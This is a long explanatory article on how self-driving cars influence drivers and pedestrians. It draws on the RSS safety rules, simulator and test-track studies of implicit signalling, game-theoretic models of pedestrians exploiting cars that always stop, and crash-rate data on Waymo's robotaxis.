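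The rule's safety depends on these parameters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B. Making B infinite would cover every case, but the car would then have to treat all traffic ahead as stationary, which in this example means keeping a distance of 60 metres. The researchers want regulators to choose the values, because these set out what drivers may assume about one another.

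When the distance becomes too short, each vehicle has a "proper response", which for the car behind means braking by at least b once the response time is over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no vehicles will collide if all of them always respond properly. The proof is by induction, like the argument for keeping a fallback plan. The vehicles start in a safe state, and whenever they leave it, the proper response returns them to a safe state before they can collide.

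*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the RSS rules, points out that each safety proof assumes other vehicles also act responsibly, an assumption that a distracted driver breaks. When that happens, the fifth rule requires the car to look for an evasive manoeuvre, assuming that the other driver will continue their present movement. There may be no such manoeuvre, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot guarantee its own safety, and it can avoid ever being surrounded only by staying off the road. RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause an accident, as the rules themselves define cause.

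The rule "Right of way is given, not taken" means that a car with priority may not drive into someone who has failed to give way. In Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' example, one car is stuck in a junction after its light has turned red. A second car has a green light but must stop because it has enough room to do so. The rule also applies when a pedestrian steps out against a red light while the car can still brake. A planner therefore cannot treat a green light as evidence that people will keep out of its way.

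By design, the rules still leave the car plenty of influence over other road users. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered a stricter reading of the duty of care, under which the car should never affect others, but rejected it because such a car would block traffic, as the frozen planner does on the slip road. A vehicle without priority may enter a junction as long as the one with priority can stop in time. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) lists this freedom to influence others as a sixth rule, under which a driver changing lanes should not wait for ever for a perfect gap. According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), RSS permits assertive driving but forbids aggressive driving.

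The RSS limit is meant only to prevent collisions. A car ahead may slow down as long as it does not brake harder than B, and the driver behind is responsible for keeping her distance. RSS would therefore allow Sadigh's car to keep slowing a human driver for no other purpose, provided that it pulled in at a safe distance. Engineers who want to prevent this must add a courtesy cost or a similar penalty.

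RSS does cover the reversing car. When two vehicles move towards each other, the safe distance must cover both of their stopping distances, and the one going against the direction of the lane has to brake harder. Suppose a cyclist approaches at 5 m/s and can brake at 3 m/s², while a car reverses at 1 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². If each has a response time of one second, they need about 10.3 metres between them. If the cyclist is closer than that, the car should not reverse, even if doing so would send a useful signal to the driver in front.

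The pedestrian in the second lane is harder to protect because each car checks only its own distance from one other road user at a time. The stopped car that made the offer is at a safe distance from her and from the approaching vehicle, but it does not check whether they are at a safe distance from each other. The fourth rule of RSS would require the approaching driver to slow down because the stopped car blocks the view. If that driver is human and does not know or follow the rule, the pedestrian can be hit even though the stopped car has complied fully with RSS.

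### What a competent driver would do

RSS needs numbers for how quickly and how hard people brake, and a model of a good driver could be one source. In June 2026, Waymo and the Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) presented such a model, ReD (Reference Driver). Waymo likened it to a behavioural crash dummy, as Dent (2026) reported in *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*. Waymo (2026) describes ReD as a benchmark for what to reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver, and uses it to assess how well its own cars avoid crashes.

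In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) simulate a driver using active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer. The simulated driver estimates another vehicle's movement from its apparent size and how fast it appears to grow. She then predicts many possible paths for it, favouring those that obey the rules of the road. If her current plan looks increasingly likely to end badly, surprise builds up as evidence does in the accumulation models. When the surprise reaches a threshold, she searches for a new combination of braking and steering. Moving her foot between the pedals takes another 0.2 seconds.

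Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on a vehicle ahead that brakes suddenly and an oncoming one that swerves across the road. They then tested it unchanged on a vehicle that turns right into the driver's path at a junction. In that test, its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator. The model also crashed in the same situations as people did. When the oncoming vehicle swerved at a medium angle, most participants collided with it, and so did the model in 82% of runs.

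These results are good evidence that the model reproduces how attentive people react to a sudden threat, but it is less clear that they establish a standard of competence. Schumann and colleagues fitted the model to the behaviour of ordinary participants, including their mistakes, and did not select especially careful drivers. Part of the delay at the junction came from the simulated driver's assumption that the other vehicle would give way. Without that assumption, the simulated driver reacted sooner and avoided nearly every crash, but became unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic.

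In its published work, Waymo has used such models to judge how its own cars react. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed fatal collisions and replaced one of the drivers with either the Waymo car or an earlier reference model. In the 16 conflicts that the Waymo car entered, it removed 93% of the serious injury risk, compared with 84% for the reference model. These results show how the car copes with other people's dangerous actions, but planning a merge requires an estimate of how well other people would cope with the car's actions.

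An engineer could investigate that by simulating the merge with the reference driver in the vehicle behind. If she crashes or has to brake hard, the manoeuvre demands too much even of an attentive driver, which would be a useful reason to reject it. Passing the simulation would be a poor reason to approve the manoeuvre, since the car will also encounter drivers who are not paying attention. If 20% of drivers are looking at their phones and never yield, the chance of yielding is at most 80%, below the 5/6 threshold, even if the reference driver always yields.

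The model also leaves out much of what happens when one road user influences another. The simulated driver assumes that other vehicles will not react to her, so she cannot negotiate with them. Schumann and colleagues leave priority at junctions without traffic lights to later work, so the model does not yet cover four-way stops. Nor does it yet include people's limits in detecting sideways movement, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Its assumptions about traffic rules and driving habits come from English-speaking countries. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so other researchers can test these limitations.

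For now, the model is more useful for predicting when a person will respond than whether they will. In one simulated run, the driver first slowed 1.4 seconds after the vehicle ahead began to brake. In the simulator study with the swerving vehicle, people typically responded 3.5 to 4.5 seconds after the swerve began. Response times may differ in a merge, but a branching plan that allows a driver half a second to react would often take the "not yielding" branch before a competent driver had begun to respond.

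## Tests of influence in simulators and staged encounters

A simulated driver reacts as programmed, so only tests on people can show whether a manoeuvre influences them. Suppose a car slows briefly as it approaches a junction, and 70% of the waiting drivers turn in front of it. To measure the effect of the slowing, experimenters also need to test the same drivers with the car at a constant speed, because 65% might have turned anyway. If they vary only the slowing and randomise the order of the trials, they can attribute the difference between the two rates to the slowing.

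Drivers may also turn without understanding what the car is doing. One driver may think it is giving way, another may notice only that the gap has grown, and a third may assume the car has broken down. A driver who has misread the car may not be ready for what it does next, so experimenters need to ask people what they thought it was doing. They also need to count collisions or measure how close the vehicles came, since a signal that leads more people to go can put more of them in the car's path.

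### Ten drivers and the 2016 planner

Sadigh tested the 2016 planner on ten licensed drivers, eight men and two women, who each had at least two years' experience. They used a steering wheel and pedals in a two-dimensional simulator. In the control runs, the car's reward covered only ordinary driving. In the other runs, it also included a term for making the driver slow down, move left or right, or cross the four-way stop first.

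Drivers' squared speed was lower when the car was trying to slow them (F(1, 160) = 228.54). They moved toward whichever side of the road the effect term rewarded (F(2, 227) = 55.58), and more of them crossed the junction first when it rewarded that (χ² = 106.41). Without the effect term, drivers kept gaining speed on the highway and generally crossed the junction second.

Each of these F statistics compares the difference between conditions with the variation expected by chance, and would average about 1 if the effect term did nothing. Chance alone would produce values this large less than once in 10,000 such experiments. A large F is strong evidence of a difference, but the difference may be small, because a small change repeated often enough also gives a large F.

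The 160 in the first result is the number of trials, but only ten people drove them. Suppose each of ten people reacts to a manoeuvre 16 times, and any two reactions by the same person have a correlation of 0.5. The 160 reactions then carry about as much information about drivers in general as single reactions from 19 different people, since 160 / (1 + 15 × 0.5) ≈ 19. Repeating trials with the same ten drivers gives a precise estimate of how those ten respond, but a much less precise estimate of how drivers vary.

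Ten people are also too few to show how common the exceptions are. If all ten had braked for the car, the true share of drivers who never brake could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. In the earlier merging example, the car should go only if more than 83.3% of drivers yield. Establishing that at the same confidence would take at least 17 drivers, even if all of them yielded.

Sadigh also plotted the drivers' paths beside the path of a simulated driver who followed the response model exactly. The real drivers moved in the intended direction but did not match the model. Getting the direction right is enough if the car only seeks to slow another driver down. If the car relies on that slowing to merge, the driver must also slow by the right amount at the right time, because the merge fails if the gap is two metres too short or opens a second too late.

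The results cover speed, position and crossing order, so they do not show what the drivers thought the car was doing or how close they came to hitting it. A driver who finds two lanes blocked will take the third without needing to know why. At the four-way stop, drivers may have read the car's reversing as an invitation to go first, or they may just have seen that their way was clear.

### Slowing briefly for a driver who wants to turn

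Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, object that studies of such planners have at best shown that the planners can work with real people, usually in a few hand-picked scenarios. They instead scripted the car's movements and measured people's reactions in detail.

Nineteen people aged 22 to 28 drove through a virtual town and turned left at its junctions. At each junction, a truck blocking the view moved off and revealed an oncoming automated car with nobody inside, 80 metres away. The car had priority and was due to arrive in either 4.5 or 5.5 seconds, depending on its speed. The participant could turn in front of it or wait for it to pass.

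The car could keep its speed, slow down for two seconds or speed up for two seconds. It could also slow by 4 metres per second over one second and regain its speed over the next, or do the reverse. Each driver met every combination of manoeuvre and starting speed 20 times in shuffled order, which gave 3,800 decisions.

Zgonnikov and colleagues estimated a coefficient for each manoeuvre, which measures how much the manoeuvre changed the odds of the driver turning first. A coefficient of 0.5, for example, multiplies the odds by e^0.5, or about 1.65. The last column below converts the coefficients into probabilities for a driver who would turn first half the time if the car kept its speed.

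| What the car did | Coefficient | Chance of turning first |
|---|---|---|
| Kept its speed | 0 | 50% |
| Slowed briefly, then recovered | 0.50 | 62% |
| Slowed for two seconds | 1.50 | 82% |
| Sped up briefly, then recovered | −0.13 | 47% |
| Sped up for two seconds | −0.78 | 31% |

The brief slowing clearly worked, but the brief acceleration had no detectable effect (p = 0.35). Allowing for chance, the true figure for the acceleration could be between about 40% and 54%, so a modest deterrent effect remains possible.

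The slowing may have worked without anyone reading it as a signal. Once the car is back at speed, it is four metres behind where it would have been, so it arrives 0.22 to 0.28 seconds later. In the same data, each extra second before the car's arrival had a coefficient of 1.82. The delay should therefore contribute 0.41 to 0.50, nearly all of the measured effect.

The experimenters' modelling supports this reading. They compared eight versions of an evidence-accumulation model, and the best one used only the car's distance and its time to arrival. Adding a term for acceleration did not improve the fit. They fitted the models without data from the two brief manoeuvres, but the best version still predicted people's decisions in them well. It did overestimate how long people took to decide to wait after a brief slowing.

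In the best model, each decision also started about two thirds of the way towards "go", probably because the navigation system had told people to turn left, so they approached each junction expecting to turn. Real drivers may be less ready to go. If so, fewer of them might turn in response to the same slowing.

Participants could press a button whenever the car's behaviour seemed confusing, weird or unintuitive. The brief slowing roughly doubled the odds of a press. The two-second slowing, which was the most persuasive manoeuvre, multiplied them by about 30, mostly among drivers who had decided to wait. Drivers also took about a quarter of a second longer to decide to go in front of a car that kept slowing.

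Zgonnikov and colleagues do not yet recommend brief slowing as a signal. It is deliberately ambiguous, since the car appears to give way and then, a second later, to proceed with priority. Passengers might also dislike the slowing. The experiment did not use collisions as a measure, so it cannot show whether the extra drivers who turned first did so safely.

### Moving towards the kerb or the centre

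A car can also signal by shifting sideways within its lane, which an observer straight ahead can see more easily than a change of speed. It isn't obvious which way the car should shift to signal to a pedestrian at the kerb. If it moves towards her, she might think it is pulling in to stop for her, or she might feel threatened.

In *Automated vehicles that communicate implicitly*, Sripada, Bazilinskyy and de Winter (2021) showed people online animated videos of an approaching car and analysed responses from 1,104 participants. For half the participants, the car shifted towards them when it was going to stop and away when it was not. The other half saw the opposite. The shift was 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2 metres, and some videos had no shift. Participants held down a key while they felt safe to cross.

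When the car was going to stop, a sideways shift towards the pedestrian made more people feel safe, and larger shifts worked better. Shifts away from the pedestrian had no clear effect on crossing in this case, and shifts in either direction made little difference when the car was not stopping. The sideways movement therefore worked better as a signal to cross than as a warning to wait, although the warning matters more for safety.

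Only about 34% of participants could explain afterwards that the movement showed whether the car would stop. Another 10% attributed it to a technical fault or a problem with the driver. In an earlier pilot with 630 people, 7% understood it. Unlike the later study, the pilot did not ask people after every video how intuitive the car's behaviour was, a question that probably gave many of the later participants a hint. Telling people beforehand that the movement carried a message made no clear difference.

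The turn indicator caused a more worrying misunderstanding. Participants found it an intuitive sign that the car would stop for them, perhaps because drivers use it when pulling over to park, but in the videos it was on just as often when the car was not going to stop. A pedestrian who reads it this way on a real street could step in front of a car that is only turning.

Oncoming drivers interpret sideways movement in a similar way. In Rettenmaier and Bengler's *The Matter of How and When* (2021), a car moved towards the edge of the road to give way and towards the centre to signal that it would go first. The pedestrian in the online videos stood on the car's near side, so moving towards her also meant moving towards the edge. In both experiments, then, moving towards the edge suggested that the car would give way. Neither experiment tested how a pedestrian on the opposite pavement would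 interpret the same movement, which would take the car away from her.

### Adding an external display

Rettenmaier and Bengler studied bottlenecks, where parked vehicles on both sides leave room for only one car and German traffic law does not settle who goes first. In a driving simulator, 31 people each approached a bottleneck at the same time as an oncoming automated car. The car either slowed to give way or kept its speed to go first. In either case, it could also shift one metre sideways, show an arrow on an external display at its front, do both or do neither. Every participant met all eight combinations three times.

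When the car gave way, drivers got through fastest if it both displayed an arrow and moved over, and slowest if it did neither. They got through faster with the arrow alone than with the shift alone, because the arrow appears at once and the car needs ten metres to move over. Participants also rated the two signals together as the easiest to understand, and there was no clear difference between their ratings of each signal alone.

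Nobody crashed into the car when it moved towards the centre to signal that it would go first. The few crashes in ordinary encounters all happened when it did not shift sideways. This is encouraging, but 31 people met the shifting car six times each, for 186 encounters in total. Even if those encounters were independent, zero crashes would be compatible with a true crash rate of about one in 60.

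In about half of the final encounters, the driver had begun to brake before the car signalled. Rettenmaier and Bengler suggest signalling earlier to avoid this unnecessary braking.

Şahin Ippoliti, Daudrich and colleagues (2023) ran a test-track experiment, described in *A Real Bottleneck Scenario with a Wizard of Oz Automated Vehicle*. Twenty-four people drove their own cars towards a gap between two parked vehicles while an apparently driverless car approached from the other side. A driver hidden in a car-seat costume was steering it, and none of the participants suspected this.

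The car's display signalled that the car was about to slow, signalled that it was about to go, or stayed blank. Each condition came up in 72 trials. Participants went first in 64 trials when the display signalled slowing, 32 when it was blank and 19 when it signalled going. But the hidden driver also drove more defensively when the display signalled slowing and more assertively when it signalled going, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the display from that of the car's movement.

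Participants' explanations suggest that both the display and the car's movement mattered. When the display signalled slowing and participants went first, about half the reasons they gave mentioned the display, and about a third mentioned the car's speed, position or distance. In five trials, participants noticed that the car was driving too fast for one that was supposedly slowing, but they trusted the display and went anyway. Trusting a faulty display in this way on a real road could cause a crash.

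*Investigating the Effects of External Communication and Automation Behavior on Manual Drivers* (Colley, Fabian and Rukzio, 2022) varied an automated car's behaviour and its external communication separately, in virtual reality. Seventeen people arrived at a four-way junction without signs, where two other vehicles were also waiting to turn left. Under the German rule that traffic from the right goes first, each of the three vehicles had to wait for another. An automated car then broke the deadlock by either going or giving way, with or without a front display and an animation projected on to the road.

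With the display and projection, people crossed in 7.9 seconds on average instead of 10.6, felt safer and kept slightly further from the car. All three collisions at this junction happened when the car went first without announcing it. Participants noticed the projection in only about 74% of the trials that had one, so a car should not depend on it alone.

Together with the bottleneck study, this is fair evidence that a display helps when the rules do not settle who goes first, provided that it matches the car's movement. But the experimenters on the test track and in virtual reality had explained the displays to participants in advance, which would not happen for a driver who meets one for the first time. Some of Colley and colleagues' participants could not tell whether a red signal told them to stop or meant that the car was stopping. On the test track, 11 of the 24 participants asked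 for colours, but they disagreed about which of these two meanings red should have.

### When the signal changes or the manoeuvre is unfamiliar

A car that reverses its signal can be worse than one that never signalled. At the end of their experiment, Rettenmaier and Bengler simulated a fault in an automated car approaching a bottleneck. At 50 metres, the car signalled that it would give way by showing a green arrow and moving to the edge of the road. At 30 metres, it stopped detecting the other driver, showed an orange arrow instead, moved back and drove on. All 31 drivers noticed the change, but 15 of them crashed.

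In two earlier studies by the same group, which used one signal at a time, about 95% and 97% of drivers crashed. Using both signals therefore seems to have helped, although the studies were separate experiments with different people. The simulated car did not react to the driver once it had signalled, whereas a real car with a working fallback plan would at least try to stop. But the drivers had enough time in theory to avoid the crash, and about half still crashed. A planner that replans several times a second therefore needs to treat an offer to give way as a commitment and withdraw it only if keeping it would be more dangerous.

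Unfamiliar manoeuvres cause trouble even when the car announces them. In a separate scenario, Colley and colleagues' participants approached a green light while a fire engine was coming from a side street. An automated car in the side street either pulled on to the kerb to make room for the fire engine or drove into the junction to keep people safely out of it. In both cases, its displays announced the fire engine. There were no collisions when the car pulled over and six when it blocked the junction. Five participants said they could not tell whether the moving arrows on the car's side meant that a fire engine was coming or that the car would drive on.

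At the deadlocked junction, participants also felt less safe when the automated car gave way than when it went first, and found its behaviour harder to understand. Some were confused because the car was indicating left while announcing that it would wait. These findings make the car's behaviour at the four-way stop in the 2016 study look less clearly helpful. Drivers may accept an offer to go first and still find it more stressful than watching the car go, so the number of people who cross first is a poor measure of whether the car has helped them.

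### What these tests cannot reach

Except for the 2016 study, these experiments tested scripted signals rather than planners. A script lets researchers give every participant the same manoeuvre, but they cannot use it to study what happens when a driver hesitates, the planner responds and the driver reacts in turn. Engineers could test this in a simulator, and would need to if their car relies on influence.

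None of the six experiments included a cyclist, and a signal that works for one road user may endanger another. For example, a car that moves 1.2 metres towards the kerb to reassure a pedestrian leaves less room for anyone cycling along it. Another limitation is that the online participants could not look around to check for traffic lights or other traffic.

The left-turn and virtual-reality studies both relied on people in their twenties. Colley and colleagues expect unfamiliar behaviour to affect older drivers more, but their experiment could not test this.

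A simulator also removes the danger. Colley and colleagues suspect that their participants would have driven more cautiously on a real road, which would mean the collision counts are too high. The test track was more realistic, but the cars usually approached at only 10 to 12 kilometres per hour, and nine of the 24 participants said they had trusted the car from the start because nothing dangerous could happen in a controlled test.

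Some participants used that safety to experiment on the car. When the display announced that the car would go first and people went first anyway, eight of the 23 reasons they gave were that they wanted to test what the car could do. Twice, the hidden driver had already entered the gap and had to reverse out because a participant insisted on going first. It is unclear whether people would do this on their way to work, or keep doing it once the novelty wore off.

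People also learn quickly. Rettenmaier and Bengler's participants got through the bottleneck faster with each encounter in a single session. A session of an hour or two cannot show how drivers and pedestrians will behave after meeting the same cars every day for a year, when they have learned which signals to trust and how readily the cars stop.

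## Influence on public roads and how people adapt to it

San Franciscans have shared their streets with driverless cars for years, and in 2025 some noticed that the cars were driving more assertively. Bindley (2025) collected their accounts in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* and interviewed Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo.

Ludwick said Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", which it needed to do to expand in such a busy city. He said cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane. A human driver would cross the double yellow line to get round it, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

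Several software changes would fit the company's stated aim. Engineers could let the planner accept smaller gaps, put more weight on progress, or improve its predictions of when people will give way. Some of these changes could make the cars more assertive without relying on anyone to give way.

In press accounts, a Waymo at a multilane four-way stop set off together with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn. Another began to accelerate as soon as a pedestrian had walked past its front. In 2026 a Los Angeles Times columnist described riding in a Waymo that nudged into bumper-to-bumper traffic to turn left while other drivers gave it nasty looks.

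Nobody can tell from such scenes how the planner was designed. The car at the four-way stop may have used a neighbouring car as a shield, copied a habit from recorded human driving, or calculated that it was its turn. The car turning left may have relied on another driver braking, or it may have crept forward, ready to stop, until a gap appeared. The accounts also apply only to Waymo, since Tesla and Zoox run their own software.

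Officials have so far acted on narrower questions of traffic law. In September 2025 police in San Bruno saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket, because California did not yet let them cite a car without a driver. MotorBiscuit reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, had opened an investigation into Waymo cars that allegedly passed stopped school buses. Hoodline (2026) reported at least 19 cases before a software recall and further incidents afterwards. Opening an investigation does not establish that the cars broke the law, and a car might pass a school bus because it failed to recognise the signals rather than because it was driving assertively.

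### When stopping sends the wrong message

Before Waymo changed its driving style, Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen studied the trouble that hesitant self-driving cars cause. They analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos that enthusiasts had filmed while testing the cars. They found that the cars had particular difficulty with yielding, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023).

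In one clip, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street with no pedestrian crossing. A driverless car slows as it approaches, and the two adults wave it on. Instead, it stops next to them for 11 seconds. The family starts to cross, the car moves off, and they jump back on to the pavement.

A human driver would probably have understood the wave and driven on. When the car stopped anyway, the family could reasonably think it was letting them go first. It then stopped yielding just as they started to go, like the faulty car at the bottleneck in Rettenmaier and Bengler's simulator. Ignoring the wave wasted everybody's time, but the danger came from moving off after 11 seconds without checking that the family was still waiting.

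Brown later filmed driverless cars at four-way stops in the United States and saw similar hesitation. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) describes how the cars stop, take a long time to decide, and sometimes start at the same time as another car, which makes them stop again. Other drivers cannot tell whether the driverless cars are going. In The Conversation, Brown writes that self-driving cars tend to stop in the middle of the road whenever they detect a problem.

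His colleague Hannah Pelikan, who filmed driverless shuttle buses, argues that human interaction has no "time-out mode". A planner may treat stopping as doing nothing, but people nearby still have to interpret the stop and respond to it, so the stopped vehicle influences them as a by-product. Pelikan suggests that a car should move promptly when people make room for it.

These studies show in detail how misunderstandings develop, but not how common they are, because people are more likely to upload a strange encounter than an ordinary one. The 2023 footage is also several software generations old. The researchers agree with Waymo that hesitant cars disrupt traffic, but a car can decide faster without taking priority more often. The family would have been just as safe if the car had stopped promptly and waited until they had crossed.

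### A car that always stops

A car that reliably stops for people causes a different problem once they learn that it will. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analysed this as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who would rather die than swerve has an advantage.

At most crossings today, pedestrians give way even when they have priority, because they are more likely to be hurt in a collision and the driver may be drunk or distracted. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) argues that a self-driving car removes this uncertainty because it is never drunk or distracted and obeys the law. Pedestrians who know this can step out whenever the car has enough room to brake.

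The table below gives invented payoffs for one pedestrian and one car, in seconds of lost time. A collision counts as 400 seconds for each side, which is far too low but makes the numbers easy to work with.

| | Car prepares to stop | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | pedestrian 0, car −4 | pedestrian −400, car −400 |
| Pedestrian waits | pedestrian −4, car −1 | pedestrian −4, car 0 |

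Suppose a pedestrian would have to wait four seconds for an autonomous car to pass. If the car always prepares to stop, she loses nothing by stepping out, so she does it every time. Each pedestrian who does this delays the car by four seconds. If a new one arrives at least every four seconds, the car never gets through.

Now suppose the car keeps going with probability q. The pedestrian loses 400q seconds on average if she steps out and four seconds if she waits, so she waits if q is above 1%. A human driver who fails to notice pedestrians 5% of the time therefore makes her wait without intending to.

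Millard-Ball's argument also depends on pedestrians knowing which cars are driverless, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* points out. If they cannot tell, and human drivers fail to stop 5% of the time, stepping out is worth the risk only once more than 80% of the traffic is driverless. But Waymo's white Jaguars are easy to recognise by the sensors on their roofs, so people could start treating them differently long before then.

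In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara and Markkula (2018) worked out how a car and a pedestrian would act if both played as well as they could. Their model divides the road into squares, and each moves forward one or two squares per turn. Both lose time by going slowly and lose much more if they collide. The calculation works backwards from the end of the encounter to find the best choice at every position. When the two can signal only through their positions, the best strategy for each includes a small chance of letting a collision happen.

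In the table, this balance occurs when the car keeps going 1% of the time and the pedestrian steps out 0.25% of the time. Neither can then do better by changing strategy. The car loses about one second per encounter instead of four, but about one encounter in 40,000 ends in a collision. If each of Waymo's 1.53 million California rides in September 2026 had included one such encounter, about 39 would have ended in a collision. The table also has two stable outcomes without collisions. In one, the pedestrian always waits. In the other, the car always stops, as Millard-Ball predicts.

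*Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust* (2022), a review of the same line of work, rejects deliberate collisions as unethical and considers milder penalties, such as sounding the horn, spraying water or coming uncomfortably close. A milder penalty has to be more frequent to have the same effect. A horn that bothers a pedestrian as much as losing eight seconds deters her only if the vehicle sounds it on more than half of her attempts to step out. The model cannot settle whether it is moral for a company to do this to strangers.

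The same problem affects merging. A fallback plan makes it safer for a car to rely on influence, because the car can drop back if the driver behind refuses to make room. But a driver who has learned this has less reason to make room.

A failed attempt to influence a driver leaves the car worse off even when nobody gets hurt, as in the earlier merging example. In an experiment at a simulated junction, *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (2023) gives the car 2 points for getting through and −8 for an emergency stop, so proceeding has a positive expected score only if the human driver stops more than 80% of the time.

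### How people treat the cars

Waymo's cars often failed to yield to Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post when he tested them at a marked crossing in San Francisco in late 2024, as Ionescu (2024) recounts in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*. Fowler tried more than 20 times, and the cars stopped about three times in ten, according to his own account, quoted by Slashdot. They stopped only sometimes when he crossed with a companion or put one foot on the road, but they did stop when he darted into the street.

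Fowler's test contradicts the idea that the cars always yield, but it supports Millard-Ball's prediction that they yield to people who step out in front of them. This combination is worrying because it rewards people for taking the more dangerous option. However, the evidence is thin. Six stops in 20 attempts is compatible with a true stopping rate anywhere from about 12% to 54%, and Fowler tested only one crossing, without a matching count for human drivers.

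Stepping into the road is also safe only when the car has enough distance to stop. The Los Angeles Times columnist describes a nine-year-old who darted into the road outside a school in Santa Monica. A Waymo travelling at 17 miles per hour braked hard but still hit the child, who was not seriously injured. Pedestrians who have learned that the cars stop may not know how much distance the cars need to do so.

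Evidence that people systematically take advantage of self-driving cars comes mostly from outside normal traffic. The 2022 review cites a questionnaire, a video analysis and Millard-Ball's model, though the model is only a prediction. In an online experiment, *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that people took a self-driving car's right of way, and that they repeated this less often when the car adapted its driving to punish them. Online participants risk nothing, so they may be bolder than people on a street.

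A better test would count how often people step out in front of driverless and human-driven cars at the same crossings over many months. Researchers would also need to distinguish pedestrians who take advantage of driverless cars from those who use their right of way. A pedestrian who stops giving way at a marked crossing may only be claiming the priority that impatient drivers used to deny her. Millard-Ball suggests that cities could respond with streets designed for pedestrians, although they could also put up fences and enforce jaywalking laws.

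### Influence that wears off

Drivers can also learn to resist a car designed to influence them. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) tested a planner like Sadigh's in 36 encounters per person, 12 each on a highway, at a junction and at a roundabout. The car's reward fell as the human drove faster, so it acted to slow people down. Ten people drove in a simulator, and 45 others watched animations online and chose their next move from a menu.

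The autonomous car influenced people at first, but by the last encounter online participants were passing it more often and simulator participants were getting further along the road. The roundabout was an exception online, because participants rarely yielded there even at the start. Everyone in the simulator had practised without the autonomous car until they reached expert scores, so better driving probably doesn't fully explain the change. But participants earned points for progress, which gave them an unusually clear reason to find ways round the car.

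Sagheb and colleagues proposed making the car less predictable. One method adds random variation to its actions. Another rewards the car for keeping people unsure whether it wants to avoid a collision:

reward = ordinary reward + λ × the person's uncertainty about the car's aims

They tried the second method on a drone that repeatedly crossed the path of 11 people walking through a room. One version of the drone always gave way when a person came within a fixed distance. The other was unpredictable, switching at random between giving way early and late. Over 25 crossings with each version, the unpredictable one spent less time backing away from people.

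The comparison doesn't show that unpredictability caused the improvement. It didn't include a third drone that always gave way late, which might have done just as well by being more aggressive. The ordinary drone also didn't clearly lose its influence. It backed away for longer in the last eight crossings than in the first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) describes a later planner that tries to predict how people will adapt. The car maintains an estimate of the driver's current strategy and of how its own actions will change that strategy, so it may give up some reward now to keep its influence later. Twenty people drove alongside a car using this planner, one using a version of the 2016 planner, and one using that same version with random variation.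 They met each car 30 times on a highway and 30 times at a junction.

All three cars influenced people at first, but by the end only the car that modelled adaptation still slowed drivers on the highway and crossed ahead of them at the junction. It had fewer collisions at the junction than the other two, while its collision rate on the highway was about the same as the car with random variation. Participants found the car that modelled adaptation harder to predict than the others and felt they had to change their own driving more.

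Cars can keep influencing people by being hard to predict, but this could cause the same confusion as the hesitant cars in Brown's videos. A pedestrian who is unsure whether a car will avoid hitting her may wait, as planned, or she may panic and run. The effects may also spread to other traffic. Sagheb and colleagues warn that cars that repeatedly merge in front of people could make those people drive more aggressively.

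A predictable car should, however, keep any influence that benefits people, even as they learn to avoid the rest. The cars in these studies mostly acted to hold people back, so people gained by learning to resist. But a driver who has met several cars that back up to let her cross has good reason to go sooner the next time.

Learning in a city also differs from learning in a laboratory because a person who works out how one Waymo behaves can apply the lesson to every car running the same software, but an update can make that lesson wrong. The pedestrian who was startled when a Waymo accelerated behind him told Bindley he then thought somebody had changed the programming. If he had been crossing in front of the car and relying on its older, more patient behaviour, the acceleration could have been dangerous.

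### What crash rates leave out

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by US insurers, published a study of Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Jacobs in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Over about 50 million miles, these rates amount to roughly 64 crashes instead of 203.

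The institute left out minor crashes because human drivers often don't report them, but the Waymo and human data still differ in other ways. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits below 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and the study did not cover motorway driving. Waymo's cars drove nearly half their miles without passengers, so there were fewer people to injure. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the study does not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver.

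Waymo claims even larger reductions in injury crashes, including 92% for pedestrians and 82% for cyclists. It attributes much of a 96% reduction at junctions to how its cars respond when other vehicles run red lights. Coping with other people's mistakes is valuable, but it leaves open how well people cope with a car that drives assertively.

The institute's data end in 2024, so they cannot show the effect of changes that people noticed in 2025. Even up-to-date figures might miss a moderate effect. If assertive driving raised the crash rate by 25%, the next 50 million miles would bring about 80 crashes instead of 64, a difference that chance could easily produce. Over that distance, crash rates could reveal only a very large increase in danger.

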